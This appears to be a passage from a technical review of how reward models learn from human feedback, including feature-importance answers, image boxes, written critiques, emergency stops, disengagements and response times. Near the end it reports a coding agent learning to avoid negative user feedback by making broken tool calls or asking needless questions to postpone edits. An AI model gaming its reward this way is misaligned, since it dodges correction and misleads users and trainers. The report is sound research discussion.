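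The simulations avoided this problem because the simulated people listed exactly the features with nonzero weights. Feature comparisons and swaps each helped, and using both took the fewest examples to find the right reward. Their advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Leaving features off the list is also most informative in that case, because five features can be swapped.

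A flight-booking task used descriptions of preferences that real people had written for an earlier dataset, such as "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 identified which of eight features were relevant to each description. Across 20 reward functions, the combined method again learned faster than comparisons alone, even though some descriptions were messy.

In a further study, 36 people answered questions about mushrooms, and the results resembled the simulations. But the researchers gave participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. The study therefore shows that people can report reasons they have been given, but it did not test how well people know their own reasons.

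### When importance depends on context

A single weight for each feature can't represent everything people mean by importance. Distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly matters when it is off. Under a model with fixed weights, a person who said "distance mattered" when the stove was hot and ignored distance when it was off would look inconsistent. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separates the stable preference for safety from the changing relevance of the feature.

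Their method learns a "calibrated" version of each feature, which depends on the rest of the situation. If s is the situation and φᵢ(s) is a feature, such as distance from the stove, the reward is

R(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s).

With the stove off, the calibrated feature φ′ should give every distance about the same value. To learn φ′, the system shows a person two situations, and the person says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or that they are equal. "Equal" is the right answer for two positions near a cold stove. Ordinary preferences between situations then determine the weights. In the terms of Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, the first stage is closer to representation feedback.

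The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. The weight of the block, the fullness of the cup, the sharpness of the utensil and the heat of the stove changed how much various distances and angles mattered. The comparison methods learned a shared representation from preferences on 1 to 50 training tasks. In this first stage, every method received 100 questions if context affected one feature and 300 if it affected all three.

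When context affected one feature, the new method was up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 preferences about the final task. It matched the other methods with about a tenth as many of these preferences. The new method had an advantage in this test because the researchers assumed that people could say which feature depended on context, and used all 100 questions on that feature. When context affected three features, the researchers had to divide the questions among them, and the method's lead was smaller.

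Twelve people taught a robot how a utensil's sharpness and the heat of a stove should affect its behaviour. They rated the calibrated features above the original ones after 25 questions and higher still after 50, but the ratings improved little more by 100. Six of them shared the most common view of how sharpness should change the robot's distance from a person, while the other six had five different views. A context rule learned from one group may therefore suit many other people poorly.

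### Marking parts of an image

People often find it easier to point at what matters in a camera image than to name it. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) developed EXPAND for this in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. The primary feedback is critique rather than comparison, so the person judges a single action as good or bad. The person also marks boxes around the relevant objects. An object detector and tracker proposes boxes and follows them from frame to frame, so the person mostly removes irrelevant ones.

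EXPAND trains the agent on the person's feedback and the game's own reward, without a separate reward model. The agent predicts the future reward of each possible action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If the person calls an action good, training reduces the gap between its predicted reward and the highest one. If they call it bad, training pushes its predicted reward below that of the best alternative by a fixed margin.

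The boxes enter through altered copies of the image. EXPAND blurs everything outside the boxes by several different amounts and keeps the person's judgment the same. It trains on these copies and adds a penalty if blurring changes the predicted values:

penalty = average distance between Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a).

Here Q is the predicted value of action a, s is the original image, and s′ is a blurred copy. As with the mushroom swaps, the method changes what the person didn't mention and requires the prediction to stay the same. Blurring has the advantage of needing no list of features.

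The tests used a simple taxi game and four Atari games. A trained agent supplied the good and bad judgments, and hand-written rules marked the relevant objects with boxes. EXPAND needed about 35% fewer samples to approach the best performance in the taxi game and Pong. In the racing game *Enduro*, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while an earlier method that used only judgments needed 120,000. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it did no better than the same agent without boxes.

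The same boxes were much less useful in other training methods. One method penalised the agent whenever its internal attention differed from the marked areas, and the agent failed to learn a usable strategy in any of the five games. Another trained a second network to predict the boxes for new images, and it helped only in Pong. Blurring or cropping images without using the boxes didn't help, which indicates that the improvement came from the human information and not just from more images.

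EXPAND also beat judgments alone in a test with human trainers on *Enduro*, with three runs of each method and the same 30 minutes of human time. The trainers averaged 2,026 judgments with boxes and 2,405 without.

Boxes show where to look, but not which property of an object matters. In the cube task, a box around the larger cube would not separate its size from its colour. Words can, and Hwang and colleagues also tested their written reasons on camera images. In the picking task, a reward model trained only on comparisons scored 17% after the colours were swapped, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned to favour the colour. Training on picking and pushing together with reasons raised this to 71%, and training on four tasks with reasons raised it to 96%. Training on four tasks without reasons gave 53%, so part of the improvement came from variety in the training data.

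Another test made the background colour misleading and used several reasons. When the colours were swapped, accuracy on pushing was 37% for two tasks without reasons and 79% with them. The more successful version required only that the stated reason explain more of the choice than everything else. In the cube task, where one reason explained every choice, a stricter rule that treats everything unmentioned as tied worked better. The stricter rule seems to suit cases where people have only one reason.

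### Written reasons for language models

People who compare language models' answers often explain their choices in free text. Recent work uses these explanations to train generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Training usually rewards the model for naming the better answer, but with only two options, it can often do so for a bad reason.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with those that people had written for HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a smaller specialised reward model for 44%.

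Their training method uses three levels of reward for a properly formatted answer:

- 0 for naming the wrong answer
- 1 for naming the right one
- 1 + λ for naming the right one with a critique that matches the person's.

Another language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and measures their overlap. In a check on 49 examples, GPT-5 mini judged critiques correctly 86% of the time when it could compare them with a human critique and 49% of the time when it could not, so the human critiques added information that the model lacked.

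People had written critiques for only some of the 164,000 training pairs, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the critique reward for the rest. They kept updating this model as the reward model's writing changed. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the critique reward raised scores on all seven benchmarks by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 71.3% to 73.8%. The researchers then used the reward models to train language models. Judges preferred the language model trained using the reward model with critiques in 52% of comparisons and the one trained using the reward model without them in 39%. The rest were ties.

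Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues applied the critique reward only to examples with human critiques, the reward model did worse than one trained without critiques. They think this happened because equally good critiques could earn different rewards on the two parts of the data. But Hwang and colleagues' robot reward model still benefited from reasons when only a quarter of its comparisons had them. Whether missing critiques or reasons do harm evidently depends on the training method.

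*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) supports the main finding. Training models only to choose correctly made their reasons agree less with people's. Also rewarding them for matching human reasons raised agreement from 25% to 37%, though most of their reasoning still differed from what people wrote.

Whether better critiques lead to better choices is less settled. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, compared several methods on a common set of 60,000 preferences, of which 12,000 had human critiques. Their own method turns each critique into a checklist of points that a good critique should make. One model learns to write such checklists for new examples, and another labels each point in a critique as correctly covered (m points), missing (u) or incorrect (e). The score is

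score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers three points correctly, misses one and gets one wrong scores 0.67. Getting a point wrong lowers the score more than leaving it out. The checklist is also used when all the model's attempts name the wrong answer. The model is then given a list of the points it missed, but not the right answer, and tries again.

The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for two base models.

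| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarding correct choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Also rewarding agreement with human reasons (12,000 pairs) | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, earlier ways of using critiques barely improved on choices alone, and sometimes did worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method in the fourth row, which can use only examples with human reasons and had a fifth of the data. But the method of Wang and colleagues used all 60,000 pairs, and its advantage nearly disappeared here.

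Li and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones improved accuracy. On Gemma, accuracy fell to 67.4% when they used checklists only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, no better than training on choices alone. It fell to 66.7% when the checklist writer learned from human critiques but was not trained further on the other preferences. The critiques were useful mainly as examples for learning what to check in other pairs.

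A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, converted the human critiques into the first checklists, so some of its knowledge may have entered the reward model. That knowledge can't account for all of the improvement, because performance rose steadily as the number of human critiques increased from zero to 12,000 while the 60,000 preferences stayed the same. Language models trained against the resulting reward model also improved. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, training with preferences alone lowered the score from 84.8% to 83.7%, while the new method raised it to 87.1%.

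### Highlighted passages and gaze

Annotators can also highlight the parts of an answer they like or dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected highlights on 277 long answers, along with reasons that annotators chose from a list or wrote themselves. Annotators marked about five disliked passages per answer and only one liked passage for every two answers.

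The researchers had the original language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrite the disliked passages one at a time. They paired each revision with the version before it to make a new comparison, with the revision as the winner. This turned the importance answers into primary feedback, and the researchers trained the language model on it directly, without a separate reward model. Human judges compared answers from the resulting models, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

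| Pairs used for training | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| Two original answers, ranked by a person | 1465 |
| Original answer and first revision | 1525 |
| Original answer and final revision | 1612 |
| Successive revisions, 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Successive revisions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The 169-point difference between the first and last rows corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The difference is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points, because the judges made only 263 comparisons across all the models. The larger number of pairs wasn't the main cause of the difference, since 277 successive revisions did nearly as well as 1,303. Simply imitating the final revisions didn't help, and gave a rating of 1377.

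No one checked that each revision was better than the previous version. An intermediate version may be worse if, for example, its new first half contradicts its old second half. Annotators showed moderate agreement on which answer was better, but negligible agreement on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that people weren't asked to mark every fault, so a missing highlight doesn't mean approval. That undermines the assumption about unmentioned features that worked for mushrooms. The rewriting method doesn't need that assumption, because it uses only the faults people marked.

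Gaze could provide similar information without an extra question, because it can be recorded while people read. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, found that adding eye-tracking features to a reward model helped it predict human preferences more accurately. They used gaze data generated by models, as laboratory recordings are expensive and raise privacy concerns. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) provides real recordings of people reading preferred and rejected answers, and compares them with synthetic gaze data.

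Synthetic gaze can't show what a particular reader cared about, because it depends only on the text. In the notation used earlier, I(r; f | c) is zero. Any improvement must come from general reading patterns that the reward model would otherwise have to learn. Real gaze could contain information about the individual reader, but people also look longer at passages that are merely difficult or surprising.

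### Features that people can name and models can use

A person's answer about which feature mattered is useful only if the person can express the feature and the model can connect the answer to something it measures. Driving suits these questions because people understand speed and distance. Features inside a neural network often have no familiar names like these, which Basu and colleagues saw as the main limitation of their method. The context method of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also starts from features that people can interpret, although they suggest that language models could write the features as code.

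A fixed list can mislead the system if the real reason is missing from it. If a passenger dislikes sudden braking but the list contains only the seven driving features, they may choose speed as the nearest option. The formula for feature answers assumes that one of the listed features was responsible, so the system will adjust the weight on speed and become more confident in the wrong explanation. An "I don't know" option limits the damage if the passenger uses it.

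Free-text reasons don't require a list of features, but they have to be interpreted. In tests of Hwang and colleagues' robot reward model, replacing one standard reason with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy on the swapped picking task from 82% to 87%. However, those paraphrases all referred to the same visible difference in size. A comment that an answer "feels evasive" is harder to connect to particular words, and different readers may mean different things by it.

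Even a clearly named feature may be hard to change without changing others. A program can swap the smells of two mushrooms in a data table, but Peng and colleagues note that swapping the toxicity of two pieces of writing is much harder. Making a passage less toxic will usually change its tone, length or meaning as well, so the new pair no longer isolates the feature the person named.

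## Emergency stops and other by-products of ordinary use

People have to be asked for importance answers, which takes up their time. With an emergency stop, the system only has to record what the person did anyway. But the person doesn't explain what was wrong, so learning from a stop requires an assumption about the choice they were making. Three published models use different assumptions, and the same stop can lead to different conclusions depending on the model.

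### Halting or letting the run continue

Jeon and colleagues treat a stop as an implicit comparison between two runs. If the person does nothing, the robot completes its planned run. If they press the button, the robot stays where it is until the time runs out. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies:

P(stop) = exp(β·R(halted run)) / (exp(β·R(halted run)) + exp(β·R(full run))).

Suppose someone stops a robot's four-step run after step 2, and there are two candidate rewards. The steps earn +1, +1, −3 and −1 under the first reward, and +1, +1, 0 and +1 under the second. If the robot earns nothing after it is halted, the halted run is worth 2 under both rewards, while the full run is worth −2 under the first and 3 under the second. With β = 1, the stop has a probability of 0.98 under the first reward and 0.27 under the second, so the stop favours the first by about 3.7 to 1.

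The result depends on the reward for standing still, because in this model a halted robot repeats its last position and keeps collecting any reward attached to it. If the robot continues to earn +1 for each remaining step, the halted run has a total reward of 4, and the odds in favour of the first reward fall to about 1.4 to 1.

### Choosing when to stop

The person could also have stopped the robot earlier or later. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, include those options. They assume that the person can see the whole planned run and chooses the best point at which to end it:

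P(stop after step t) = exp(β·R(first t steps)) / Σₖ exp(β·R(first k steps)).

The sum covers every k from 0, where the run never starts, to the last step, where nobody stops it. A four-step run therefore has five options. With β = 1, the two candidate rewards give them these probabilities:

| Run ends after | Total under first reward | Probability | Total under second reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
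| 0 steps | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 step | 1 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 steps | 2 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 steps | −1 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 steps (no stop) | −2 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.52 |

A stop after step 2 favours the first reward by about 3.3 to 1. Letting the run finish favours the second reward by about 45 to 1.

This model works less well for long runs, because every step adds another chance to stop, while real supervisors mostly leave harmless behaviour alone. If all the steps of a 100-step run earn 0, the 101 options are equally good, and the formula gives a 99% chance that the person stops the robot at some point. The first model gives 50% for the same run.

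### Stopping after mistakes

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, model a supervisor who becomes more likely to intervene as mistakes add up. They use a hazard, a term from survival statistics for the chance that an event happens now if it hasn't happened already. For each step t, let Δₜ be the difference in value between the best available action and the one the agent took, assuming that it acts optimally afterwards. The hazard at step τ is

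h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) · Δₜ),

where the sum runs over the steps up to τ. A larger λ describes a less forgiving supervisor. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of older mistakes. The probability of a stop at step τ is h(τ) multiplied by the chance that no stop came earlier.

In the example, suppose that the best action would always have earned +1 and that no action affects later options. The mistakes are then worth 0, 0, 4 and 2 under the first reward, and 0, 0, 1 and 0 under the second. If λ and ρ are both 0.5, the probability of a stop after step 3 is 0.86 under the first reward and 0.39 under the second.

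A stop after step 2 is impossible under both rewards, because the robot has made no mistakes by then. The hazard model can explain a stop just after the robot makes a collision unavoidable, since that action rules out a good future. It is less able to explain a stop by a cautious person who presses the button while the robot could still swerve. The other two models explain this earlier stop easily, because they assume that the person knows what the robot is about to do.

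Baur and colleagues treat a run that ends without a stop as right-censored, as a medical study treats a patient who is still alive when the study ends. The stop might have come later, so the likelihood includes only the probability that none had come by the end of the run. This probability is 0.02 under the first reward and 0.47 under the second, so the unstopped run favours the second by about 26 to 1.

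### Evidence from silence

In both calculations, an unstopped run is much stronger evidence than a stop. But this assumes that the person was watching. If they were watching with probability a, and would never have pressed the button otherwise, then

P(no stop | R) = (1 − a) + a · P(a watching person lets the run finish | R).

In the stopping-time example, even a little inattention makes a large difference.

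| Probability that the person was watching | Odds in favour of the second reward after an unstopped run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 24 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 |

A stop doesn't have this problem. Only someone who is watching can press the button, so *a* multiplies the likelihood of the stop under both rewards and cancels out, leaving the odds at 3.3 to 1. There is also usually a lot of silence, so the errors from misreading it can add up. A system that treats three unattended runs as supervised will favour the second reward by about 90,000 to 1, even though those runs give no evidence for either reward.

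People who supervise software agents often aren't watching closely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. New users let the agent proceed without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But fewer checks don't always mean less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often during complex tasks.

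For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65% of the code it produced survived into the final version, compared with 56% when people and agents shared the writing. The researchers say the code may have been better or users may have checked it less. The security results fit the second explanation better, since the mostly agent-written code introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the shared code. A reward model that counted every surviving line as approval would have learned from some of those vulnerabilities.

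### What a stop leaves open

In the first two models, the likelihood depends only on the rewards along the run that the person saw, so neither model can show what the agent should have done instead. Two candidate reward functions that assign the same rewards along that run get the same likelihood, even if the best behavior is to go around a rug to the left under one and to abandon the task under the other. The hazard model does compare the agent's action with the best alternative, but only through the difference in value, so it doesn't identify which alternative was best.

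Stops also provide little information about situations where nobody stops the agent, as with the two harmless ways of folding shirts. When Baur and colleagues mapped the rewards learned from each type of feedback in a small grid world, stops clearly marked the unsafe and low-reward areas but gave little guidance about where to go. The people in these experiments were simulated using the same hazard model for stops that the learner used.

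The choice to press the button may also be informative. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who turns a robot off has also decided not to correct its movement or give it an instruction. This suggests that turning it off was the most suitable response, perhaps because the whole plan was bad and not just one movement. They call this choice among types of feedback a "meta-choice" and give it its own likelihood, based on how much reward each type could be expected to produce.

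### A robot that learned from disengagements

*LaND*, the pavement robot introduced earlier, was an early real-world test in 2020. A person followed it with a remote control and took over when it hit something, drove into the street or turned into a driveway. They then put it back on the pavement and switched autonomy on again. Because someone was always watching, a stretch without a disengagement was evidence of acceptable driving.

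The researchers collected 17.4 km of driving in about six hours. The robot saved a camera image, its steering command and the state of the autonomy switch every half metre, which produced 34,800 data points, including 1,926 disengagements. The neural network took an image and a series of planned steering commands and predicted the probability of a disengagement at each future step. Disengagements were rare, so the researchers filled half of each training batch with sequences that ended in one.

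While driving, the robot evaluated thousands of possible steering sequences, chose the one with the lowest total probability of disengagement, carried out the first command in it and planned again. Avoiding disengagement was its only goal in these tests. The system controlled only the robot's heading, so it presumably couldn't avoid disengagements by standing still.

On 2.3 km of new pavements, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements. A robot trained to imitate the driving data averaged 13.4 metres. A reinforcement learning method that received −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise averaged 2.0 metres, although it learned from the same signal and dataset. How a system uses disengagements therefore matters a great deal, but the comparison isn't exact because the researchers had to rebuild the competing methods without some of their original assumptions.

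After the researchers added data from another 1.3 km, the average distance on that route rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. They tested the robot on the same 1.3 km, so some of this improvement may reflect familiarity with the route. They also described constant monitoring as "both tedious and costly", and the disengagements were free only because someone was already paying for that supervision.

### Preferences visible in a room

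People also leave evidence about their preferences when no robot is present. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that enters a room where a person, Alice, has been living. If a fragile vase in a busy part of the room is still intact, Alice has probably been taking care not to break it. The robot can infer this even if she forgets to mention the vase.

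Their method considers everything Alice might have done in the T time steps before the robot arrived. The likelihood of a candidate reward is

P(observed room | R) = Σ P(history | R),

where the sum runs over all histories that end with the room as the robot finds it. The formula assumes that Alice usually chose actions with higher reward but sometimes made errors. The method searches for the reward that makes the observed room most probable and then adds it to the reward for the robot's assigned task.

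Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds against three alternatives. One robot followed the assigned reward alone, another was penalized for any change to the room, and the third was penalized for actions that made other states harder to reach.

| Test | Assigned reward alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Reward inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
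| Toy train that moves by itself | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apples to collect, with no task assigned | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Train that needs a new battery, with only the door assigned | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

In the second test, the penalty for change led the robot to break the train at once, because a broken train stays in place. In the apple test, two apples had appeared in a basket since Alice started, and the robot correctly inferred that it should pick more. In the battery test, one battery was missing and the train was running. The method inferred that Alice liked running trains but also, wrongly, that she disliked batteries, so the robot did the right thing partly for the wrong reason.

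The last test failed because Alice had no reason to go near the vase. It would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival, like an unwatched run, provided no evidence about preferences. The method gave the vase almost no value, and the robot broke it. When the researchers assumed that Alice could have started anywhere, the robot avoided the vase, because some of her possible routes passed through it.

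The amount of time also matters. Suppose a careless person would break the vase on one trip in ten and a careful person never would. An intact vase then favours "careful" by only 1.1 to 1 after one trip, but by about 190 to 1 after 50 trips. Overestimating the time T did little harm when the robot only had to learn what to avoid, but more in the apple test, since someone who has collected only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want them much. Underestimating T left the robot unsure about Alice's preferences.

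These were proofs of concept. The method needed a complete model of how the world changes and a hand-written list of features, and it worked only in small environments. It also misses preferences that are satisfied without human action, such as Shah and colleagues' example of wanting oxygen in the atmosphere. The state of a room is most useful for learning what not to disturb. Inferring tasks from it is riskier, because the robot may carry on with Alice's old project when she has asked for something else.

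### Taking over from robots

In current robotics research, supervisors usually take over the controls instead of just pressing a stop button, which also gives some information about what the robot should have done. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several ways of using these takeovers. HIL-SERL stores the person's actions both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. Sirius treats a takeover as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot and weights the data accordingly. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when the takeover begins, so the robot can learn even if the person controls it poorly.

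*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently people time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked when they would step in. For both operators, the timing of more than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second, between viewings. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A penalty on the moment just before a takeover will therefore often fall on the wrong action.

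Their system still gives −1 for the step before an intervention and +10 for completing the task. But it predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average, and it chooses actions whose worse outcomes are relatively good. It reached 94% success in a simulated box-arranging task, well ahead of RLIF, and over 90% within an hour on two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene but a trained program made the corrections, so those results test the timing signal more than the quality of human corrections.

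The hazard model of Baur and colleagues can allow for slow reactions, because earlier mistakes still raise the chance of a stop. A mistake's weight is multiplied by ρ at each step. In their simulations ρ was 0.1, so only 1% of the weight was left after two steps. For a robot controlled 30 times a second, ρ would have to be about 0.93 for a mistake to keep half its weight after ten steps.

A takeover may not indicate danger either. *UniIntervene* (2026) concludes that slow, unproductive behaviour is the main problem in training robots under human supervision, ahead of catastrophic failure. A fixed penalty for each takeover treats a robot that is making no progress the same as one that is about to break something.

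### Interrupting software agents

Coding agents receive many more reactions than robots do. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work afterwards in 45.7%. By the calculation used earlier for emergency stops, knowing whether the user interrupted provides at most 0.26 bits per turn, while knowing whether the user objected provides at most just under 1 bit. Users also put their objections in words, so they can explain the problem.

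*The Verification Horizon* (2026) turns users' replies into training data by treating each one as an implicit judgment of the assistant's previous turn. For example, a user who rephrases a request probably thinks the assistant misunderstood it. A language model labels each reply as positive or negative and must quote the words that support the label. It also records whether the user's judgment was fair, since people sometimes blame an assistant for following their own unclear instructions.

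Users sometimes interrupt an agent because their plans have changed, not because they disapprove of its work. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents by updating the request partway through a task. Baumann and colleagues classified the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. A stop model that doesn't account for these changes will lower the reward for behaviour that the user was happy with until their plans changed.

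Companies already use such by-products to train deployed models. Cursor trained Tab, the autocomplete model in its code editor, on users' responses to its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar method for Cursor's coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company gives users a new version of the agent, converts their responses into rewards and uses those rewards to train the next version. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, this cycle takes about five hours. The agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the agent also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better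 work. Because users can't reject an edit the agent never made, it could avoid them, for example, by making broken tool calls or by asking unnecessary questions to postpone edits.

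## Response time as a measure of how strong a preference is

Response time is another by-product of ordinary use. A computer can record how long someone takes to compare two options without asking them anything more. Psychologists have found that people tend to answer faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times could help measure preference strength, about which comparisons alone provide little information. The mathematics is well developed, but most of the encouraging results come from simulated response times.

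### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which comes from psychology, describes a decision as a noisy accumulation of evidence. The person starts with no evidence for either option. Evidence then builds up at an average rate equal to the reward difference, r = R(A) − R(B). After τ units of time it is

E(τ) = rτ + W(τ),

where W is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of τ. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches a barrier at +a first, and B if it reaches −a first. A cautious person has a higher barrier, so they answer more slowly but make fewer errors. The model counts only the time spent deciding. Reading or looking at the options comes before that and is called non-decision time.

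Two formulas follow from the model:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

mean time = a · tanh(ar) / r, or a² when r = 0.

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so the drift-diffusion model makes the usual prediction about choices and adds one about response time.

The table uses a barrier of 1 and counts a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1.

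| Reward difference | Chance of choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

When the difference grows from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change, but the mean time halves.

In each row, the reward difference r equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. To see why, let Y be the choice and T the time. With a barrier of 1, the evidence at the moment of answering is Y. It also equals rT plus noise that averages to zero, so the mean of Y is r times the mean of T. For any other barrier a, the ratio is r/a.

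The mean time is the same for r and −r, so times alone give the size of the difference but not its sign. A single time is a poor measure even of size, since at a difference of 2, times have a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Under the model, mistaken answers for a given pair take as long on average as correct ones, so a slow answer doesn't indicate that the choice was wrong.

### A loss that tolerates errors in predicted times

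The ratio is easy to calculate when many people answer the same pair. Most preference datasets have only one answer per pair, so the mean time has to come from a model that predicts it from the options. If t is the predicted mean time, a simple loss is

loss = (Y − r · t)².

Training with this loss moves r towards the mean choice divided by t, so any error in t passes directly into the reward. If the true difference is 2 and t is 10% too high, the estimate is 1.82.

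Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, add a correction:

loss = (Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)².

T is the time the person actually took, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, learned from the choices alone. If t is too high, the measured times will be lower than t on average, and the correction term makes up for most of the error. For a single pair, the remaining error works out as

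error in r = (error in r₀) × (error in t) / t.

In the example, suppose r₀ is 1.8, which is 10% too low, and t is again 10% too high. The new estimate is 1.98, which is only 1% too low, because the two errors multiply. Small errors in the preliminary estimates have no first-order effect on the result, a property statisticians call Neyman orthogonality.

One version of the method uses half of the data to train the two preliminary models and the other half to train the final reward model. Another version skips the separate model of times and calculates t from r₀ with the drift-diffusion formula.

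The correction works only if the measured times are right. If every recorded time includes some extra reading time, a model trained on those times will predict the extra time too. T − t then averages zero, so the correction disappears and the estimated reward difference is too small. Sawarni and colleagues argue that misjudging non-decision time has only a higher-order effect, but in this one-pair calculation it is first-order.

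### How much the times can add

Sawarni and colleagues also prove how precise the estimates become for linear rewards as the dataset grows. The result is easiest to see for a single pair with a barrier of 1 that people answer n times. The variance of the estimated difference is approximately V/n, where

V = cosh²(r) from choices alone, and V = r / tanh(r) from choices and times.

The function cosh² grows exponentially, while r/tanh(r) is close to r for large r. The last two columns of the table show how many answers are needed to bring the standard error down to 0.2.

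| True difference | V, choices alone | V, with times | Answers needed, choices alone | Answers needed, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 60 | 33 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 2.1 | 354 | 52 |
| 4 | 746 | 4.0 | about 18,600 | 100 |

At a difference of 4, people choose the worse option about once in 3,000 answers. Without response times, the only evidence of the difference's size is how often these rare errors happen. As the difference approaches zero, V approaches 1 in both cases, so response times add almost nothing for near-ties.

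The benefit is smaller for an ordinary reward model than in the example, because such a model doesn't have to learn about each pair separately. With a linear reward, choices between closely matched options also help determine the weights, which can be used to predict the large differences in reward. The example also assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model exactly.

### Results with simulated times

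Sawarni and colleagues tested their loss on linear rewards, on rewards from randomly generated neural networks, and on images from Pick-a-Pic, a text-to-image dataset of about 500,000 examples. In the image test, an existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times. The new loss had the lowest error in all three settings.

One of the neural-network tests used 2,000 pairs and treated the barrier as unknown. The table compares ordinary training on choices with the two losses that use response times. Regret is the reward lost when the learned reward is higher for the worse of two new options.

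| Barrier | Squared error: choices | Squared error: simple time loss | Squared error: corrected loss | Regret: choices | Regret: simple time loss | Regret: corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Using response times lowered regret by 15% to 18% in these rows. The correction made the estimated reward sizes more accurate but barely improved the decisions. It therefore seems most useful when the sizes themselves matter, such as when an agent must choose between a safe option and a risky one.

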